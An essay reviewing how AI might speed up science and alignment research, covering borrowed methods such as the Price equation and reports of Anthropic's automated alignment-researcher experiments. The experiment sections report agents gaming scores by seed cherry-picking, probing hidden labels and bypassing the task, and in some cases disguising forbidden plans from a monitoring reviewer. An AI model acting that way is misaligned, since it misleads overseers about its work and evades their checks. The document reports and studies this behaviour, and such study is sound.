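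If AI advances mainly by connecting fields, forecasts of a Nobel-level discovery before 2030 and general automation around 2050 could both be right. One brilliant connection between fields could amount to a Nobel-level discovery, while matching professionals in every occupation requires all the other skills too. If AI advances mainly through better reasoning and judgement, the two milestones should come closer together, since the same improvements would help with both.

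Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports an older survey on a broader question. In 2023, almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. None of these surveys covered how AI would make its discoveries, so they can't show whether experts believe it will advance science mainly by connecting distant fields.

The growth models leave out recombination almost entirely. Benjamin Jones acknowledges the argument that AI could overcome the burden of knowledge, but his model includes creative search only as one task among others, and he accepts that this loses some insights. Jones and Tonetti combine all ideas into a single stock, so two ideas from neighbouring fields count the same as two from distant ones. Davidson and colleagues link sectors, but the links spread productivity from one sector to another. Some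 forecasts leave out science. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.55 percent over ten years, but he excludes any change in how science works because he thinks large changes are unlikely within that time.

The models that include distance between ideas, such as those of Gans and of Bazzichi and colleagues, don't predict dates. A forecaster who wanted to include the thesis would have to add at least two quantities to the existing growth models, and no one has good estimates of either. These are the number of new connections that each result makes possible and the share of research time spent testing them.

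### What forecasters could watch for

Several developments over the next few years would shift a forecast towards one view or the other.

| What to watch | If AI mainly connects fields | If AI mainly advances within fields |
|---|---|---|
| Results from one model over time | A burst of results that join distant fields, then a decline until new findings arrive | Steady output for as long as the laboratory adds computing power |
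| Order in which fields speed up | Fields with scattered literatures produce many confirmed results despite slow tests | Fields with cheap, quick tests lead, however compact their literature |
| Tests of AI research | Agents match human methods by importing techniques from outside machine learning | Agents match them through better choices and execution inside it |
| Citations between patents | Links between distant sectors strengthen where companies use agents | Output rises within sectors while the links stay the same |
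| Automation of separate research tasks | AI finds and combines ideas well long before it can run a whole project | Idea generation improves together with experimental design and interpretation |

Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. If it repeats the ratings every year, they could show whether finding and combining ideas is being automated faster than the other tasks. But the ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, and a high score for producing ideas would not show whether those ideas connected distant fields.

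A burst of results followed by a decline would be easy to misread, because agents might also have run out of easy problems within a single field, or a company might have stopped announcing results. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to record how far apart the combined ideas were in every result and count the failed attempts. They would also have to keep the model and its computing budget fixed long enough to see a decline, which companies that release a new model every few months have little reason to do.

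## Which alignment research AI could speed up

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what they should and detecting when they do not. AI research agents are unlikely to speed up all of it equally. An agent that connects fields well has an advantage only where other fields contain something useful, and a laboratory can act on its proposals quickly only where checking them takes little time and effort. The table sorts some current work by these two conditions.

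| | Cheap to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Useful knowledge in other fields | Proving that software can't crash with a memory error; measuring how traits spread through a model during training | Predicting the motives of future AI from how the brain learns; designing oversight by groups of AI agents |
| Useful knowledge mostly in AI research | Training a model to flatter users less; using a weak model to supervise a strong one | Finding failures that no benchmark covers; getting a model to reveal what it knows |

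In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) argues that human intelligence comes mainly from a fairly uniform learning algorithm, centred on the brain's cortex, that is different from language models and more powerful. If so, neuroscientists may know more about the AI of the future than AI researchers do. But the argument will be hard to check until neuroscientists work out how the cortex learns or somebody builds such an AI.

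Oversight by groups of agents raises a similar difficulty. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, a paper under review at the Alignment Journal, considers what happens when AI agents approve each other's actions and the reviewers may be misaligned. Economists have long studied how firms and committees keep their members honest, but an experiment with today's agents may not show how more capable ones would behave.

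### What earlier imports needed

Alignment researchers have already borrowed from neuroscience, complexity theory and algebraic geometry. The central ideas carried over, but they had to redo much of the surrounding work.

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to represent patches of natural images with as few active elements as possible. The elements came to resemble the edge detectors in the brain's visual cortex. Interpretability researchers now apply this principle, called sparse coding, to the internal activity of language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers at Anthropic separated the activity of 512 artificial neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which responded to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script. They kept the goal of explaining data with few active elements, but needed a faster way to find the elements and a new way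 to tell what each one meant. Vision scientists can look at an edge detector, whereas researchers studying a language model have to read the texts that activate a feature and see how the model behaves when they turn the feature up or down.

AI debate came from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover. Suppose two AI systems disagree about the sum of about a million numbers, too many for a human judge to add up. One states the sum of each half of the list, and the other picks the half it disputes. After 20 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that people could supervise AI in this way on questions they can't answer themselves. The mathematics assumes that the judge never errs on the small final question, but real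 judges sometimes do. Few real questions divide as neatly as a sum, and a dishonest debater can build an argument so tangled that even its opponent can't find the flawed step. Complexity theorists had no reason to study these problems, so researchers have had to design new rules for debates and run experiments with human judges.

Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to study models in which many settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. The standard statistical penalty for a model with d parameters is about (d/2) log n, where n is the number of data points. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe showed that when many settings produce the same behaviour, the penalty is about λ log n, where λ can be much smaller than d/2. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a × b has two parameters. If the right answer is always zero, a can be zero and b anything, or the reverse,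 and λ is 1/2, the value for an ordinary model with one parameter. Alignment researchers hope to use changes in λ to detect when a network has learned something new. They could reuse Watanabe's formula, but nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so they had to develop ways of estimating it by sampling. The theory also describes an idealised form of learning, and researchers don't yet know how well it fits the training methods that companies use.

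An agent that had read complexity theory could have suggested debate as an alignment method in an afternoon, but it could not have learned from that reading how human judges go wrong.

### Evolutionary theory and reinforcement learning

A newer import concerns reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely. It can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, set out to describe how such a trait changes from one training step to the next. Their formula turned out to be the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations:

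ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and T is the average of s over all the model's answers. The weight ω is an answer's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. If a training step makes each flattering answer 20 percent more likely and each of the others 20 percent less likely, the covariance between ω and s is 0.1, and flattery rises from 50 to 60 percent. Training increases flattery whenever flattery tends to accompany whatever earns the reward.

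The second term, E[ω × Δs], covers changes in the trait score of a given answer. It is zero for a trait such as flattery, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It is harder to handle when the trait is a feature inside the network, because training may change how the network represents that feature. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by training only the later layers and measuring the feature in an earlier, fixed layer. They applied one imported method to the output of another, since the features they tracked came from sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers had developed from sparse coding.

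To test the formula, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right 10 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, then measured how far wrong suggestions pulled its answers towards them. Estimates from the Price equation closely followed the measured change.

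This result is less impressive than it sounds because the equation is true by definition. The experiment tested whether researchers can estimate the equation's terms from a sample of answers. Such estimates are useful for monitoring a training run, but the equation does not explain why a trait accompanies reward.

People had also made the broader connection between these two fields long before language models existed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits Börgers and Sarin with showing in 1997 that a standard learning rule, taken in very small steps, becomes the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. In that equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average.

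Applying a formula directly from another field can still mislead. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives how a model shifts between several behaviours during ordinary gradient training. The resulting formula resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, but the two differ greatly for rare behaviours. Suppose a behaviour makes up 1 percent of what a model does and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. Its share would at first grow by 99 percent per unit of time under the replicator equation, but by only about 2 percent under ordinary gradient training. A biologist who expected it to spread like a rare trait would therefore overestimate its growth rate by a factor of about 50. The two formulas agree only under a different training rule, called natural gradient ascent.

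Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the same question as Soubki and colleagues. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures during training make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues consider such measurements crucial for designing interventions that address the root cause of misaligned traits. Evolutionary biology also uses the terms "trait" and "selection", but this is weak evidence that the theory came from there, because AI researchers had already been describing training as selection. *Physics of RL*, for instance, borrowed its style from physics and used a simplified mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes a model more likely to reason about how to earn reward. The equation that Soubki and colleagues recovered is clearly linked to biology,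 but van der Weij's framework may have developed within AI research.

### Automated alignment researchers

The most direct evidence on agents comes from two experiments at Anthropic. Both involve problems where the useful knowledge comes mostly from AI research and results are easy to check.

#### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on a weaker model's error-prone labels. They score a method by how much of the gap it closes between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach with perfect labels. If those accuracies are 60 and 80 percent, a method that reaches 70 percent scores 0.5.

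Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent proposed ideas, trained models and analysed the results in its own isolated computing environment, and shared its findings with the others on a forum. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. After five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, the agents' best method scored 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. On the invented scale above, those scores are about 79 and 65 percent.

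The newsletter Import AI (2026) described the result in April with the words "automated research beats humans". But the comparison was uneven, because the people were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts for scoring.

The agents' methods had mixed results on new tasks and models. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to checking mathematics and computer code, adjusting only the settings. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried a method with Anthropic's production systems and a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw a clear enough signal from the larger model, and note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

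The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one.
- They retrained a model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.
- They worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose.
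- On code, they ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both the weak and the strong model unnecessary.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and after they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. An automatic check is therefore useful only to the extent that it can withstand an agent that makes hundreds of attempts to pass it.

Some of the agents' methods used concepts from outside AI, such as evolution strategies and minimum description length, an idea from information theory that treats learning as compression. But machine learning researchers had adopted these long ago, so the agents did not need to search distant fields for them. The agents did best when they could browse all of their colleagues' findings instead of searching a database by keyword, which does favour wide reading. Wen and colleagues compare this to the way researchers who read broadly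 find connections that a targeted search would miss. They observed this in development runs, which they did not repeat at full scale.

#### Correcting ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten failures, including flattery, deception, invented facts and obedience to harmful requests. Four agents first surveyed the literature on each failure. Five others, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and testing them on small models. Each method had about 30 minutes on one powerful chip.

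The design made cheating harder than it was in the earlier experiment. The agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions. The score was the geometric mean of improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them. A hidden benchmark and simulated conversations then tested whether the change was genuine.

For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of tests mattered.

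The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with experience of alignment research, who had up to eight hours to work on them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct contest. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher, so the agents' advantage may come largely from making more attempts for the same money.

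General ability may have suffered a little. A method failed the researchers' check only if a model's score on a general test fell by a clearly significant amount. The best methods all passed, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single fall was significant. If training had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in 1,000 times. The results were not fully independent, because several shared a starting model, but a real loss still seems likely.

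The agents mostly stayed close to familiar work. For flattery, 98 percent of their methods followed one well-known paper and trained the model on its own answers with the flattery removed. For power seeking, 95 percent used the same general technique. Tang and Yang also found that agents stay near their starting papers. This did no obvious harm here, since scores kept rising as the variety of methods fell slightly. When Chen and colleagues rejected proposals that an AI judge considered unoriginal, novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for human ideas. In the simulated conversations, the more original method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery.

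The two experiments had different results on whether guidance helps. Wen and colleagues found that agents did much better when each began with a different research direction. In the later study, starting from human ideas made no difference. One likely reason is that the later agents began with a literature survey, which may have supplied the variety that the earlier ones lacked. Wen and colleagues also gave their agents loose directions, and found during development that committing to specific ideas in advance worked badly.

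Reading the field's own literature seems to have helped. In tests on flattery, removing the literature survey cut the improvement from 29.4 to 20.7 percent of the maximum possible, though each figure comes from a single run.

Monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from its reviewer. The true rate could be higher, because the monitors may have missed some cheating.

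In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, and the model trained on the best one scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The best attempt was picked by its score on the same audit the agent was trying to improve, so the real gap is probably wider. Even so, a weaker model helped align a stronger one with only about 2,400 training examples.

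### Proofs about software

Formal verification, or proving that a program has a certain property, draws on logic and the theory of programming languages, and its proofs are easy to check. It has usually taken experts a long time, including about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. AI models that write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics may be able to do this work much faster, since a proof checker can test both kinds of proof.

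This could help alignment researchers indirectly, by strengthening the software that confines and monitors AI agents. But a proof covers only the property somebody has written down, so a library proven free of memory errors can still return a wrong answer. Nobody knows how to state "does not deceive its users" as a precise property of a network with billions of parameters, so AI can't yet prove it. Turning such a concern into a precise statement is conceptual work, which is much harder to check than a proof.

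### Borrowed concepts or new ones

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson applies his general case for carrying ideas between fields to AI risk. He complains that communities around online thinkers invent their own abstractions and trust them too readily, because members trust each other more than they trust outsiders. He believes this has misled people about AI risk, and that they would do better to use established concepts from biology, culture or economics. He doesn't name a concept that failed or one that should replace it.

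The Price equation partly supports Hanson, since researchers who had known it would already have had the formula they needed. Other writers have found that borrowed concepts don't answer the hardest questions. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began by treating circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, as organisms competing to survive training. The writer came to think that this picture assumes we can already tell where one circuit ends and another begins, which is the main problem. This is less of a problem in biology, where researchers can usually count animals without first defining what an animal is.

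Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that the current language for describing models is probably holding back alignment research, and that better concepts would fit the way training works. One candidate is the "cognitive pattern", a computation inside an AI that influences its actions and gains or loses influence through selection. The concept is new but draws partly on biology, so Betley and Hanson may disagree less than they seem to. Alignment researchers could borrow the mathematics of selection and still need their own account of what training selects.

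An AI agent could help alignment researchers borrow from other fields by listing established theories that resemble a new concept. Judging whether the resemblance holds is harder. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which experiments can test, from conceptual research, which rests mainly on argument. People can evaluate conceptual work by judging the arguments or by studying the process that produced them. For example, they can test whether a system that reasons carefully on checkable questions also does so on other questions.

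Both approaches have to deal with output that sounds right but is wrong. Wen and colleagues found that many of Claude's research ideas seemed principled in the abstract but failed in practice. They could discover this by running the experiments, but a conceptual argument about future AI may never be tested this way. Chen and colleagues cite a warning by Bowkis and others that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks of this kind, because humans who misjudge the work would miss the agents' errors.

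Wen and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. They also argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train agents for work that is hard to grade. But researchers can confirm that a supervision method works only where they already have correct labels, so they would have to trust it on conceptual questions without being able to confirm that it works there.

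Better peer review is a more modest remedy. The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Its boards include researchers from other fields, such as Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, and Jacob Tsimerman, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit distance disproof. Reviewers like these could tell whether an argument uses the expert version of their field or only the public one. But there are few such reviewers, and agents could produce papers much faster than the reviewers could read them.

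The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened in 2025 with about £15 million, also funds researchers in other fields, such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, to work on alignment problems. It states open questions in those fields' terms, which could make an agent's search easier because a well-posed question greatly reduces the number of pairs worth checking. Experts working on the problems would also be available to judge the agent's proposals, which Schwartz found necessary when Claude's connections were correct but uninteresting.

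### Whether AI capabilities would gain more

An idea from another field that helps alignment researchers can also help people who build more capable systems. *PRICE-RL* uses the Price equation to improve reinforcement learning for designing biological sequences. The same calculation produces a warning sign of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Weak-to-strong supervision also helps both groups, since a company that can train strong models on poor labels can train them more cheaply.

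Chen and colleagues expect capabilities research to get better feedback than alignment research. Tests show whether a new coding method works, but some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and rarely even then. Benjamin Jones's model of research bottlenecks shows how much this could matter. If AI could perfectly do, at no cost, the work that takes up 60 percent of spending on capabilities research but only 30 percent of spending on alignment research, capabilities research would speed up about sixfold and alignment research about twofold. The percentages are invented, but any similar difference in how much of the work AI can do would produce such a gap.

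Connecting distant fields might narrow the gap between alignment and capabilities research. Far fewer people work on alignment, so they have probably left more of the useful links to other fields unexplored. If so, an agent that searched those fields would find more that is new to alignment researchers than to capabilities researchers. But many of the links would be in conceptual work, where a laboratory would need years or a trusted expert to tell which are sound. A company that wanted alignment to keep pace could give it a larger share of its agents and computing power, or delay stronger models until the slower checks were complete.
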